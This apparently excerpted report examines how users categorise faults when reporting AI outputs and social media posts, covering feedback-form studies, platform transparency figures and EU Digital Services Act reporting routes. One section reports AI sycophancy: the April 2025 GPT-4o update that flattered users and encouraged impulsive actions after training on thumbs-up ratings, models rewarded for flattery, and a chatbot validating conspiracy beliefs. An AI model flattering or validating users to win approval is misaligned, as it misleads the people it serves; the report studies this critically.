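Users who ticked "bias" also ticked "offensive", but the "bias" box still adds information because some content, such as an obscene joke, can be offensive without being biased. Suppose 100 people tick "offensive" and 20 of them also tick "bias". Separate boxes let the company find those 20 reports, while a merged box would show only 100 reports of "offensive or biased" content. If reports of bias then doubled to 40 while the others fell from 80 to 60, the merged count would still be 100.

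The merger also makes old and new data hard to compare, because it splits "Offensive or inappropriate" between two new categories and there is no simple way to convert last year's count. The new label keeps a form of the word "bias", which the researchers elsewhere recommend replacing with plainer words such as "unfair" or "one-sided".

The legal category involves a similar trade-off. Adding "potential" addresses users' actual worry by making it clear that they needn't be sure a law has been broken. But a leaked home address and a copied photograph may need different specialists, and someone now has to sort the reports before passing them on.

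A company with few reports can have staff read each one and record bias separately. One with millions could show the merged preset first, then ask users who choose it whether the answer treated a group unfairly. The usual objection to nested menus is that they add a click, but this one would add it only for those users. Frik and colleagues acknowledge that recording bias separately may help with compliance, so whether to merge depends on who will use the data.

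### What 13 interviews can show

Interviews like these can show how a confusion arises, because the researcher can watch someone hesitate and ask why, but they can't show how common it is. If 7 of 13 users misunderstand a form, the true share among similar people could be from about 25% to 81%. A problem that none of the 13 has could still affect a fifth of users.

The evidence for individual presets is even thinner. The researchers spread ten scenarios over the 13 users, so only one or two people received each scenario first, although some users tried more than one. The remark about users who chose "Stereotyping or bias" may therefore describe very few people. The researchers also changed some wording between sessions.

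The participants were aged 36 to 70 and imagined problems with a shopping site. People who ask a chatbot about medication might interpret "unsafe" differently. The evaluators all worked for eBay, which also funded the research and employed two of the four authors. The academic researchers ran the user tests themselves to limit bias. The conflict of interest seems minor because the study mostly lists shortcomings, including those of eBay's own forms.

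The study didn't score category accuracy, although the scenarios would have provided an answer key. A larger experiment could give several hundred people the same faulty answers, randomly assign them the old or the new presets, and compare their choices with the experts' labels. The comparison would have to account for the merging of "bias" with "offensive", which turns every confusion between the two into a correct answer and so would raise accuracy even if users understood the faults no better.

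### Why most users report nothing

Users never assign most faults to a preset category. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of the reports an AI tool wrote for them. Those who do respond are self-selected and may differ from those who don't.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about why they don't give chatbots better feedback. They mean feedback within the conversation, such as corrections, rather than reports to the company. The interviews led them to four barriers:

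| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the task | Starts again or does the work alone |
| Verifiability | Gives unsupported or invented information | Skips the checking |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what the user means | Can't put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Gives too much or too little | Writes something like "try again" |

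The third barrier bears most directly on diagnosis. One participant said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard". Presets could help by supplying the words, if the list includes the right ones. Others didn't know they could give feedback at all, which was common among the five participants with little experience of complex tasks. Reminders may help, because people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues responded well to notices saying that they could flag wrong or harmful results.

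Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that lets users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions of an answer, and open a panel that asks questions about vague feedback. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ChatGPT for another:

| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
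| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. Participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the experiment shows that tools can improve feedback from people who are already engaged, but not that they would persuade a busy user to report a fault. The extra detail also took effort, and nine participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. They were no more satisfied with the finished texts.

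Highlighting could still be useful on a report form. If the tenant marked "one month's notice" in the summary, a developer could find the error even if the tenant had ticked the wrong preset.

Many users complain in the chat instead of through a feedback form. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of real conversations and found that negative feedback was frequent in users' later messages, while praise was rare. These complaints have no category attached, so a company that counts only form submissions will miss them.

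### Thumbs and the sycophantic ChatGPT update

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down with no preset reason attached shows whether the user approved but not why. OpenAI learned how much this can matter when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

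OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, the new signal probably pushed the model further towards sycophancy.

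OpenAI said that several changes, not only the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy. These included changes to ChatGPT's memory. It published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, based on measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. If people enjoy flattery, their approval will reward it in training and then make the new model look better in testing.

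Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, supports his concern by describing two specific problems. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so a model trained to predict their clicks scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewarded flattery. The developers stopped using predicted clicks as a direct training reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

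The people most affected by sycophancy may be the least likely to complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. It describes about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that the chatbot had validated. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down.

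A "too flattering" preset on the thumbs-down form would collect feedback only from users who had noticed the flattery and disliked it. Presets for positive feedback might reveal more. About half of the users in the eBay tests thought these would be helpful, and users suggested options such as "liked the tone" and "accurate and relevant text". If an update brought many more ticks for tone but no more for accuracy, a developer would have reason to look more closely before treating the extra approval as an improvement.

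## How accurate user reports are on social media

The eBay interviews couldn't measure how often users pick the wrong category, but social media companies are better placed to do so. When someone reports a post, the platform records the reason they chose, and a moderator or fact-checker may later decide which rule, if any, the post broke. Researchers with both records can compare lay users' choices with expert verdicts on real posts.

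User reports on social media are only partly comparable to feedback on AI outputs. Some people report posts to annoy an author they dislike or disagree with. Chatbot users have less reason to do that, so they probably send fewer reports in bad faith. Posts are also public, so thousands of people may report the same one, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has a single reader. That reader knows what they asked for and may have the source document open, unlike someone scrolling past a stranger's post.

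### What people reported as false news

Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, studied user reports from Facebook and Instagram, using data from Meta, which owns both platforms and employed both researchers. Users in France, the UK and the US had filed 97.4 million "false news" reports between 3 June and 3 July 2020. The researchers sampled 11,463 of the reported items, roughly the same number from each platform in each country. They excluded 2,004 that users had since deleted and 484 in languages other than English and French, then labelled the remaining 8,975 themselves.

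They asked whether each item made a claim that could be false, without trying to judge whether it was true. Claims that nobody could practically check also counted, such as an accusation that a neighbour had poisoned a cat. They then looked up whether professional fact-checkers had rated the item false and whether moderators had found that it broke some other rule.

Of the 8,975 items, 41.8% made a claim that could be false, and fact-checkers had confirmed that 17.3% of those were false. Multiplying the two (0.418 × 0.173 = 0.072) gives about 7% of all the reported items, or some 650 posts. The rest fall into four groups:

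| What users had reported as false news | Share of all items |
|---|---|
| A claim that fact-checkers confirmed to be false | 7% |
| A claim that could be false, but without confirmation | 35% |
| A different problem, such as spam, nudity or violence | 20% |
| Something doubtful, such as a suggestive photo that breaks no rule | 3% |
| Probably nothing relevant | 34% |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

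The last group includes political opinions, gym selfies and relationship announcements. Etienne and Çelebi suspect that people reported these out of disagreement or jealousy. But 7.5% of the items without any claim came from fake accounts or involved other offences that the post didn't show, so some of these reporters may have known more than the researchers could see.

A platform that counts a report as correct only if the post is confirmed false would count 93% of the reports as wrong. It would treat someone who reported a doubtful vaccine claim or a real scam the same as someone who reported a former partner's holiday photo.

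Etienne and Çelebi add the 35% and the 20% and write that confusion about rules and reporting features, rather than a lack of seriousness, can explain 55% of the inaccuracy. This figure is slightly too low because they divided by all 8,975 items, including the 7% that users had reported correctly. As a share of the inaccurate reports, it is 55 / 93, or about 59%. Their estimate that 62% of the items were relevant to moderators is the sum of 55% and 7%, which confirms that the 55% is a share of all items.

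The word "inaccuracy" is a bigger problem than the percentage, because many of the claims in the 35% may have been false, which would mean the people who reported them were right.

### A real problem under the wrong heading

The 20% is most useful to anyone designing an AI feedback form, because these users had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category. Moderators had confirmed many of these cases. Inappropriate or otherwise problematic content made up 23% of the sample, and moderators had found that 55% of it broke a rule other than the one on false news. That is about 13% of all items, compared with the 7% that fact-checkers had confirmed to be false. So when Meta's moderators or fact-checkers had confirmed that a reported item broke a rule, users had named the right rule only about a third of the time.

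This is a rough measure of category accuracy, and it probably understates how accurate users were. Fact-checkers review far fewer posts than moderators do, so a hoax was less likely than a nude photo to receive a verdict. The study also includes only items reported as "false news", so it can't show how often people reported hoaxes as spam or hate speech instead.

Users who misfiled reports seem more likely to have read "false" broadly than to have clicked carelessly. A fake account and an advert for a prize that doesn't exist are both false in an ordinary sense. On Instagram, users also had to choose "inappropriate" instead of "spam" and then scroll to "false news", the last of eight options, which someone trying to get rid of the form would be unlikely to do.

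Reports of nudity and violence are harder to explain this way, and Etienne and Çelebi found them more surprising. Perhaps some users read seven options, thought none quite fitted and settled for the last. Researchers can't test this with these records, but they could run experiments that vary the form.

Others may have understood the problem but reported the wrong post. Some of the items were public accusations, such as "this man is a racist, expose him", or appeals to report someone else's account. Users often reported the person making the appeal instead of the account it targeted. Similarly, some eBay users couldn't tell which part of the page a thumbs-down referred to.

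The size of the misfiled group also depends heavily on France. Scams, spam and fake offers or announcements made up 58% of the items from French Instagram, or about 865 items, which is nearly half of the whole group. French Instagram supplied a sixth of the sample but less than 2% of the original 97.4 million reports, 85% of which came from Instagram users in the US. Disputed claims were much more common in the US, where the researchers found 86 obviously false items on Instagram, compared with four in France. Users in the two countries were therefore reporting largely different problems under the same heading.

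So neither the 20% nor the 7% describes the average report on these platforms. The researchers also chose the sample to avoid repeats, although some posts on Instagram drew huge numbers of reports. Posts with very many reports were more likely to contain a claim that could be false, so the share of reports about such claims was probably higher than the share of reported posts that contained them.

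### How far to trust the labels

The 35% figure is based on the assumption that users reported posts in good faith. If any part of a post made a claim that someone could reasonably dispute, Etienne and Çelebi assumed the user had reported it for that reason. News headlines usually state facts, so about 40% of the links shared on Facebook were classed as questionable claims. A user who reported an accurate article because they disliked the politician in it would count as a credible reporter, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflates the group.

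The 7%, by contrast, may be too low, because nobody knows how many of the items fact-checkers had reviewed. They generally review posts that have already spread widely. If they had reviewed only half of the claims in the sample, 35% of those reviewed would have been false, not 17%. Without information about the unreviewed claims, the share of reported items that were false could be from 7% to about 42%.

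The researchers labelled everything themselves and published no measure of how well they agreed. To support their labels, they point out that they had classed 97% of the items fact-checkers had confirmed to be false as making a disputable claim. This shows that they rarely dismissed a real hoax, but it doesn't show how often they saw a disputable claim in a harmless post.

The researchers work at Meta, a conflict of interest they disclose. They set out to refute the idea that user reports are too inaccurate to be useful, and their assumption of good faith favours that conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check the labels because the published data omits the pictures in the posts for privacy reasons. The 7% figure is safer in this respect because it comes from fact-checkers rather than the researchers' judgement.

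### What many reports reveal together

A platform can learn more from the mix of categories that different people choose for one post than from any single report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who report a hoax choose "false news" and 20% choose "spam". For a scam, 40% choose "false news" and 60% choose "spam". One "false news" report then doubles the odds that the post is a hoax and not a scam. But if ten people report the same post and four choose "false news" while six choose "spam", the evidence for a hoax relative to a scam is

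(0.8 / 0.4)⁴ × (0.2 / 0.6)⁶ = 16 / 729 ≈ 1 / 46

The reports now favour a scam by 46 to 1, even though four of the ten people reported the post as false news. This works because people make different mistakes about different kinds of post, and it requires them to choose independently.

Etienne and Çelebi trained a classifier on how often users had reported each of their Instagram items under each of ten headings, from "false news" to "I don't like it". The classifier had no access to the post or to any information about the people involved. Its F1 was 0.56 for identifying claims that could be false and 0.63 for identifying problems that belonged under another heading.

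These scores are modest. A program that flags every item catches all the cases, and the share of its flags that are correct equals the share of cases in the data, p. Its F1, which combines the two, is 2p / (1 + p). If 41.8% of the Instagram items had made a disputable claim, as in the whole sample, flagging everything would have scored 0.59, better than the classifier. The real share on Instagram was probably lower, because such claims were more common on Facebook, but the classifier can't have scored much higher than flagging everything would have.

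It did better within single countries, with 0.84 for misfiled problems in France and 0.72 in the US, where disputed claims were the main issue. But flagging everything in France would have scored at least 0.73, because more than half of the items there were spam or scams. The test set contained only a tenth of the Instagram items, about 450 and perhaps 150 per country, so the national scores are imprecise. The experiment suggests that the mix of categories contains some information about what is wrong with a post, but not enough to replace someone who reads it.

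Counting reports without looking at their categories was less useful. A very high count pointed to a disputed claim, but counts couldn't separate spam and other misfiled problems from irrelevant posts. One person can also inflate the count. One Instagram user filed 2,962 reports about 60 posts, nearly 50 per post.

That user's reports may have been useful. Eleven of the 60 posts were in the sample, and ten of those made a claim that could be false. Another prolific user had reported ten of the sampled posts, and fact-checkers had confirmed that eight of them were false. Etienne and Çelebi therefore propose giving more weight to people whose earlier reports were relevant. These two users are hand-picked examples, and the study didn't test whether such weighting improves the classifier.

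AI developers could use a reporter's history in the same way, but combining categories across reports is harder for them. If only one tenant sees a particular summary, there is only one report on it. The developer would first have to group similar answers, such as all those that mention the Tenants' Early Exit Act, and grouping them wrongly would mix up different faults.

### What people think a flag does

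Platform records show which category someone chose when reporting a post but not what they were thinking. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged a social media post within the past month. Most belonged to marginalised groups, whom the researchers sought out because they are more exposed to online abuse.

These people generally decided by their own conscience that a post should be removed, and then looked for a category that fit. Few had consulted the platform's rules. One wished for a single button that would send the post to software to work out which rule applied. Users like these choose a category mostly to get the post removed, which may help explain why so many "false news" reports concerned something else.

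The interviewees also had very different ideas of what happens after a post is flagged. Some believed that software removes flagged posts automatically, some that people review each one, and one that staff only confirm the software's decision. Another thought that platforms deal with severe categories first. Anyone who believes this has a reason to choose a more severe category than the post warrants, although the interviews don't describe anyone doing so.

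Friends sometimes asked users to flag a post. Most of these users said they looked at the post and decided for themselves, but one said, "I might flag the post without even checking it". If friends flag posts this way, ten reports from them may contain little more information than one, and the calculation above for ten reports would give far too much certainty.

Some users recognised a problem but didn't report it because they expected nothing to happen. One woman saw a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying. She thought it should be removed but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Platform records omit cases like hers, so they understate how many problems users notice.

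Users also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Several people never heard what happened to their reports, and some assumed that the platform had removed a post when it disappeared from their own feed. Even when users are told that a post was removed, they learn little about categories unless the notice includes the rule the post broke.

None of the 25 admitted to misusing flags, though they knew that others did. This doesn't contradict the 34% of probably irrelevant reports in the Meta data, since people who flag out of spite are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026) has a similar sampling problem. It surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal content to REspect!, an independent German reporting service, and found that most gave civic reasons or concern for others. But only about 5% of Germans report content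 through such organisations, and those who do are unusually active in politics. Their motives may be quite different from those of people who use a platform's own report button.

### Recent figures from platforms

User reports have become more important since Meta's data were collected. In January 2025, as Quint and colleagues recount, the company ended its fact-checking partnerships in the US and said that it would rely more on users to report less serious violations before it acts. Some other platforms publish figures that look like success rates for user reports. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives reports and enforcements on Snapchat for the second half of 2025. An enforcement is any action against content or an account, such as a deletion or a warning. The last column comes from dividing one by the other:

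| Category | Reports | Enforcements | Enforcements per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8,246,730 | 4,238,019 | 51.4 |
| Drugs | 520,572 | 259,237 | 49.8 |
| Hate speech | 907,230 | 335,547 | 37.0 |
| Harassment and bullying | 4,538,512 | 622,465 | 13.7 |
| Spam | 2,105,039 | 177,757 | 8.4 |
| False information | 795,267 | 5,202 | 0.7 |
| Impersonation | 728,514 | 2,626 | 0.4 |
| All categories, including others | 22,125,467 | 6,858,386 | 31.0 |

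The figures for single categories aren't success rates, so they don't show that users are right about sexual content half of the time and almost never right about false information. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, explains that staff try to apply whichever rule fits, regardless of the category the reporter chose. If a user reports a scam as false information and Snap removes it as spam, the report presumably counts under false information and the enforcement under spam. The 0.7 for false information could therefore be low partly because many users found real violations but filed them under the wrong category.

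The overall figure of 31 per 100 avoids this problem, because moving a case from one row to another doesn't change the total. The figure was similar in the first half of 2025, at 32.

Snap's own percentages are even easier to misread. The column headed "% of the Total Reports Enforced" in its report gives 61.8% for sexual content. According to Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary*, this is the category's share of all enforcements, so it doesn't show how many of the reports of sexual content Snap upheld.

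The glossary also limits false information to content that is malicious or causes harm, such as unsubstantiated medical claims or denials that a tragedy took place. A student who reports a post for giving the wrong exam date is right that it is false, but the post probably doesn't break the rule. The "inaccurate" option on a chatbot's feedback form usually doesn't require malice or harm, so Snap's very low figure is a poor guide to how often chatbot users would be right.

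Jodel, a local community app, sorts reports by the reason the user selected (Jodel, 2026). In Saudi Arabia, in the second half of 2025, its moderation system acted on 70% of reported content. The share ranged from 59% for "sharing personal information" to 72% for "dating and NSFW" (sexual or otherwise unsuitable content). It was 64% for "other", which includes potential misinformation and illegal activity.

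These rates are far higher than Snap's, but they don't prove that Jodel's users are better judges. Jodel has different rules, and its figures leave out actions by automated tools. An upheld report also shows only that the content broke some rule, not necessarily the one the user picked.

Platforms also prioritize some rules over others. Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026) records action on 236,519 accounts for harassment and 6 for misinformation between March 2025 and March 2026. GamesIndustry.biz's *Nearly 26% of Discord user reports in back half of 2020* says that Discord acted on 15% of harassment reports and 43% of reports of doxxing (publishing someone's private information) in that period. Discord said it prioritized the problems most likely to cause real-world damage. Such priorities affect how accurate reports appear, because a user whose report led to nothing may have been right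 about a problem that Discord considered less urgent.

The confusion between falsehood and spam has persisted since 2020. heise online's *Bluesky* reports that "misleading content" was the most common category in user reports on Bluesky in 2025, and that the company says most of it was spam. Users may not be mistaken in choosing this category, since spam is often misleading. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* attributes a monthly decline in reports of misleading content to better detection of spam and bots, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that users posted fewer false claims.

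The platform verdicts used to judge whether user reports are accurate can also be wrong. Snap typically acts on a report within about a minute, and software makes some of the decisions. When users appealed against locked accounts in the second half of 2025, Snap reversed its decision in 7% of cases. Independent bodies that settle disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People mostly appeal against decisions that they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean that half of all verdicts are mistaken. Platforms can also make the opposite mistake and leave up a post that a user rightly reported. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) notes that it accepts disputes about posts left up, which can include such cases.

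A more informative table would compare the categories users chose with the rules moderators applied. It would show how many "false information" reports turned out to be spam, harassment or no violation. Snap appears to have the data, since it records reports by category and its staff reclassify them, but its transparency reports give only the totals for each category.

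## How social media reporting forms steer the choice of category

Platforms' published totals can't show whether a user who chose the wrong category misunderstood the post or was confused by the form. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, has made the form's influence easier to study. Under the DSA, users can report the same post on the same platform either as illegal or as a breach of the platform's own rules, using forms that differ in length, wording and legal effect.

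This is an imperfect natural experiment because users choose their own route, and those who take the longer one may be more patient or more upset than other users.

### Two routes for one post

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to offer an "easy to access and user-friendly" way to report content that someone considers illegal, meaning anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Such a report is a "notice". According to Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, it must include:

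- a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal
- its web address
- information identifying the person who reports it
- a statement that this person is acting in good faith

HateAid, a German non-profit that advises people affected by online abuse, disagrees about the third item. In *Rights without reach* (2025), it argues that platforms must let people give their name but needn't require it.

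A platform that receives an Article 16 notice must confirm receipt, decide promptly, explain how to challenge the decision and disclose any use of automation. It can also become liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. A report under the platform's own rules doesn't trigger these duties. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024), platforms could have applied the Article 16 standard to every report, but all the major ones set up two separate channels.

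Suppose a user in Germany sees a Facebook comment threatening to burn down a neighbour's house. The table shows both ways to report it. The menus come from screenshots published by Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, and by Sekwenz and colleagues, while HateAid counted the clicks needed to report an illegal threat. (Facebook's menus change over time and differ between countries.)

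| | As a breach of Facebook's rules | As illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | "Violence, hate or exploitation" | The country whose law the comment breaks |
| Next choice | "Credible threat to safety" | One of four kinds of legal issue |
| After that | Submit | One of 22 entries for German legal provisions, or "Something else" |
| Also needed | Nothing | Full name, explanation and good-faith statement |
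| Clicks | 5 | At least 15 |

The legal list includes both "Threatening the commission of a felony" and "Breach of the public peace by threatening to commit offences", and someone without legal training could reasonably choose either. The form also gives little help in choosing between reporting a breach of Facebook's standards and reporting a breach of the law, because it gives hate speech as an example of both.

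The shorter route has headings that sound like crimes, such as "violence, hate or exploitation". HateAid argues that users who choose them may give up their legal rights without realising it, especially since "report as illegal" often comes at the end of a long list.

EU DisinfoLab (2026) calls this kind of friction "sludge", the opposite of a nudge. Some of it follows from the law, since writing an explanation and confirming good faith takes time. But Article 16 doesn't require users to find the right section of the criminal code, and a platform already has the post's web address if the user opens the form from the post.

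A user who takes the shorter route may be making a sensible choice. Das NETTZ's *Between Click and Consequence* describes a test by the Spanish organisation Maldita, which sent Facebook legal notices about 58 illegal posts. Meta removed 7% of them, compared with 17% of the posts reported as breaches of its rules. The numbers are small (7% of 58 is four posts), but a user who wants a threat taken down has no obvious reason to prefer the 15-click legal route. Researchers therefore can't tell from the choice of route whether the user thought the post was illegal.

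### What users did with criminal comments

Schmid, Böswald and Jost (2026), in *Too Difficult to Report?*, studied both routes in interviews with 20 users in Germany and a survey experiment with 2,040. The report by Das NETTZ, a German non-profit, covers the same study and gives most of the figures. Survey participants saw insults, threats or racist comments that courts had already judged criminal. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a simulated reporting form based on Meta's (Facebook and Instagram), TikTok's or X's.

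They counted a category as correct if the participant's first two choices fitted the comment, whether as a breach of the rules or as illegal content:

| | Meta | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct category | 61% | 75% | 82% |
| Used the legal route | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| Gave up before finishing | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Random assignment makes the first row unusually good evidence that a form can affect category accuracy. Similar people reported the same kinds of comment, yet their accuracy differed by 21 percentage points between Meta's form and X's. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers decided which of each platform's categories fitted and may have accepted more of them on one form than on the other.

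How often people used the legal route can't explain much of the gap in accuracy, although Das NETTZ suggests the two may be connected. The share using that route differs by only two points between Meta and X, and TikTok's users did better than Meta's while hardly using it. The wording and order of the ordinary categories seem a more likely cause, but the study didn't vary these separately, so it can't show which change to Meta's form would have helped.

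Every comment was illegal, but only about 7% of participants used the legal route. The researchers also accepted other routes as correct, so the average accuracy of 73% doesn't measure how many users recognised illegal content.

Of those who chose the legal route, 27% gave up, compared with 4% of those who reported a breach of the rules. Going by the published percentages, about 150 people took the legal route and about 40 of them gave up, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But participants chose the route themselves, and some who took the legal one may already have been confused. The simulation may also have made the legal route too easy, because participants didn't have to give a real name or consent to the submission.

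Schmid and colleagues report that people also misclassified content more often on the legal route, as one would expect from a longer list of less familiar options. The same caution about self-selection applies.

The interviews help explain why so few people got that far. Most participants took one of the first categories that seemed to fit. One said he would have considered the legal option only if none of the others had covered the problem. Another thought "maybe it doesn't matter which one you click", as long as he clicked something. A third worried that signing the declaration might get her into legal trouble.

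These people may all have understood the comment. Looking back, many interviewees found the legal form manageable, and some thought the platform would take a more detailed report seriously, but they still tended to prefer the shorter route.

### Reporting what seems wrong

People may find legal categories hard to use partly because they don't start from the law when deciding what to report. In *The Digital Services Act and the psychology of social media content reporting*, Ortolani, Vahed and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people want to report a post. They showed 66 images, presented as social media posts, to 300 social media users in the EU. Earlier raters had judged a third of the images morally bad, a third morally good and a third in between. The images included scenes of bullying, terrorism and cruelty to animals, but probably none was illegal to post.

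The researchers also varied whether the person posting the image approved of what it showed. They told half of the participants (the "responsibility" group) to act as content moderators and identify harmful or inappropriate posts, while the others gave their own reactions.

Participants reported morally bad images more often than other images, and even more often when the poster approved of the scene. The responsibility group also reported more images. People who distrusted social media platforms reported fewer, although this is only a correlation.

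The poster's attitude matters when designing categories. Someone might post a picture of a person beating a dog to boast or to appeal for help, and users evidently took that into account. A preset such as "animal cruelty" fits both posts equally well, so a moderator couldn't tell from the category which one the user had seen.

This experiment measured whether people reported an image but not which category they would have picked. It also can't show whether they can tell illegal content from merely offensive content, because it included no clearly illegal posts. The German survey can't show this either, because it included only illegal posts. A test of that ability would need to include both kinds and let participants report a post, leave it alone or call it illegal.

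Ortolani and colleagues suggest extending Article 16 to lawful but harmful content, which would guarantee people a way to report it. This would simplify the choice of category only if platforms also merged the two reporting routes, because otherwise users would still have to decide whether a post is illegal.

### Asking an AI assistant for the category

If users find legal categories too difficult, software could help them choose one. Sekwenz and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in a 2026 experiment with 450 people in Germany. Each participant looked through a feed of 12 invented posts, ten harmless and two illegal, and reported the illegal ones on a form modelled on Facebook's German legal form.

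The illegal posts showed banned symbols, called for a crime, incited hatred or offered to sell medicines without a prescription. The correct choice for the medicine posts was "Something else", because the form has no entry for drug offences.

The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of three versions of the form. In one, an assistant highlighted a single legal provision and gave a short reason for it. In another, the assistant highlighted nothing and set out arguments for and against several provisions. The third version had no assistant. The assistant's advice was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

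| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct category when the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the assistant was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points with a single suggestion but by only 8 with arguments. When it was right, the two versions differed by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant but was also not enough to establish that they were equally accurate.

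The paper doesn't report how often users without an assistant chose the correct category. This is a serious gap, because neither assistant is worth having if unaided users are right 85% of the time, while both probably are if the figure is 50%.

Which assistant is better depends on how often it is wrong. If e is the share of wrong advice and the table's figures hold, the two are equally accurate when the gain from the single suggestion on right advice equals its loss on wrong advice:

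4.7 × (1 − e) = 28 × e

This gives e ≈ 0.14. An assistant that is wrong more than about one time in seven should therefore present arguments, while a more reliable one could highlight its best guess and save users half a minute. The threshold is rough because the 4.7 points represent only seven people. It may also be too high for ordinary use, because the assistant in the experiment was wrong half the time, and people who rarely see it fail may follow it more readily.

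Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the right answer, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. People were much better at rejecting irrelevant suggestions, such as a law on private photographs. The arguments seem to have added little for irrelevant suggestions. The paper describes a benefit for every kind of error, but its published odds ratios multiply to about 0.8 for irrelevant ones (10.96 × 0.07), where 1 would mean no difference between the assistants.

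The experiment also changed two things at once, because the single suggestion came without counter-arguments and was already highlighted on the form. Some people may have left it selected just because it was the default. A version with one unhighlighted suggestion would show how much of the damage came from the highlighting.

Participants also had to explain why each post was illegal, as Article 16 requires. Two trained coders rated these explanations from 1 to 5 for coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth of reasoning and overall quality. Neither assistant reliably changed any of the four ratings. According to the abstract, a single suggestion "can degrade" explanations compared with unaided reporting, but the results don't support this. The unaided group's average ratings were slightly lower (by 0.05 to 0.15 points), a difference that could be due to chance.

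Perhaps the form had already given people much of the help they needed to choose a category, since everyone had to mark the relevant legal elements and give evidence from the post. An assistant can help someone pick the right category without helping them explain the problem, and the reviewer needs the explanation too.

These results come from a favourable setting. Participants could earn a bonus for correct categories and good explanations, and they spent over three minutes on a report. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

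### Feeling heard and choosing correctly

Shim and Jhaver ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,936 adults in the United States, but it didn't measure accuracy. Participants picked one of seven objectionable posts and reported it on one of 54 versions of a flagging form. The versions combined:

- no categories, main categories only, or main categories with subcategories
- no guidelines, short guidelines, or guidelines with examples
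- a text box or none
- a closing message that a person would review the report, that software would, or neither

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54. Afterwards, participants rated how consistent and transparent the process seemed and how fully they could express their objections. Guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and a text box made participants feel able to express their objections more fully.

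Both findings concern perceived fairness. Users can feel well informed by the guidelines and still pick the wrong category, or pick the right one on a form they find frustrating. A company that chose its form by these ratings could make users happier without getting better data.

The design could have produced evidence on accuracy, because the researchers randomly varied the number of category levels. They could have scored the category choices for the clearer posts. Three of the seven posts would have been harder to score, because the researchers deliberately wrote them to fit no category or several. One of these, a sexually explicit offer that also contained a racial slur, was the post participants chose most often (30%). For the ambiguous posts, the researchers could have checked whether what users wrote in the text box showed what they objected to.

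### Who should do the classifying

Before their work on assistants, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin asked experts how much legal knowledge a reporting form should require. For *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (2025), they held 12 interviews with regulators, lawyers and people who report content professionally, and showed them diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's forms. One interviewee called it "wildly ambitious" to expect users to know the law. A regulator said that even lawyers struggled to decide whether some posts were illegal. The interviewees also noticed that legal categories overlapped with one another and with the platforms' own rules.

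One legal adviser disagreed and didn't think platforms expected much legal knowledge from users. The researchers interviewed no ordinary users, so the interviews are better evidence of how difficult the law is than of how users respond to that difficulty.

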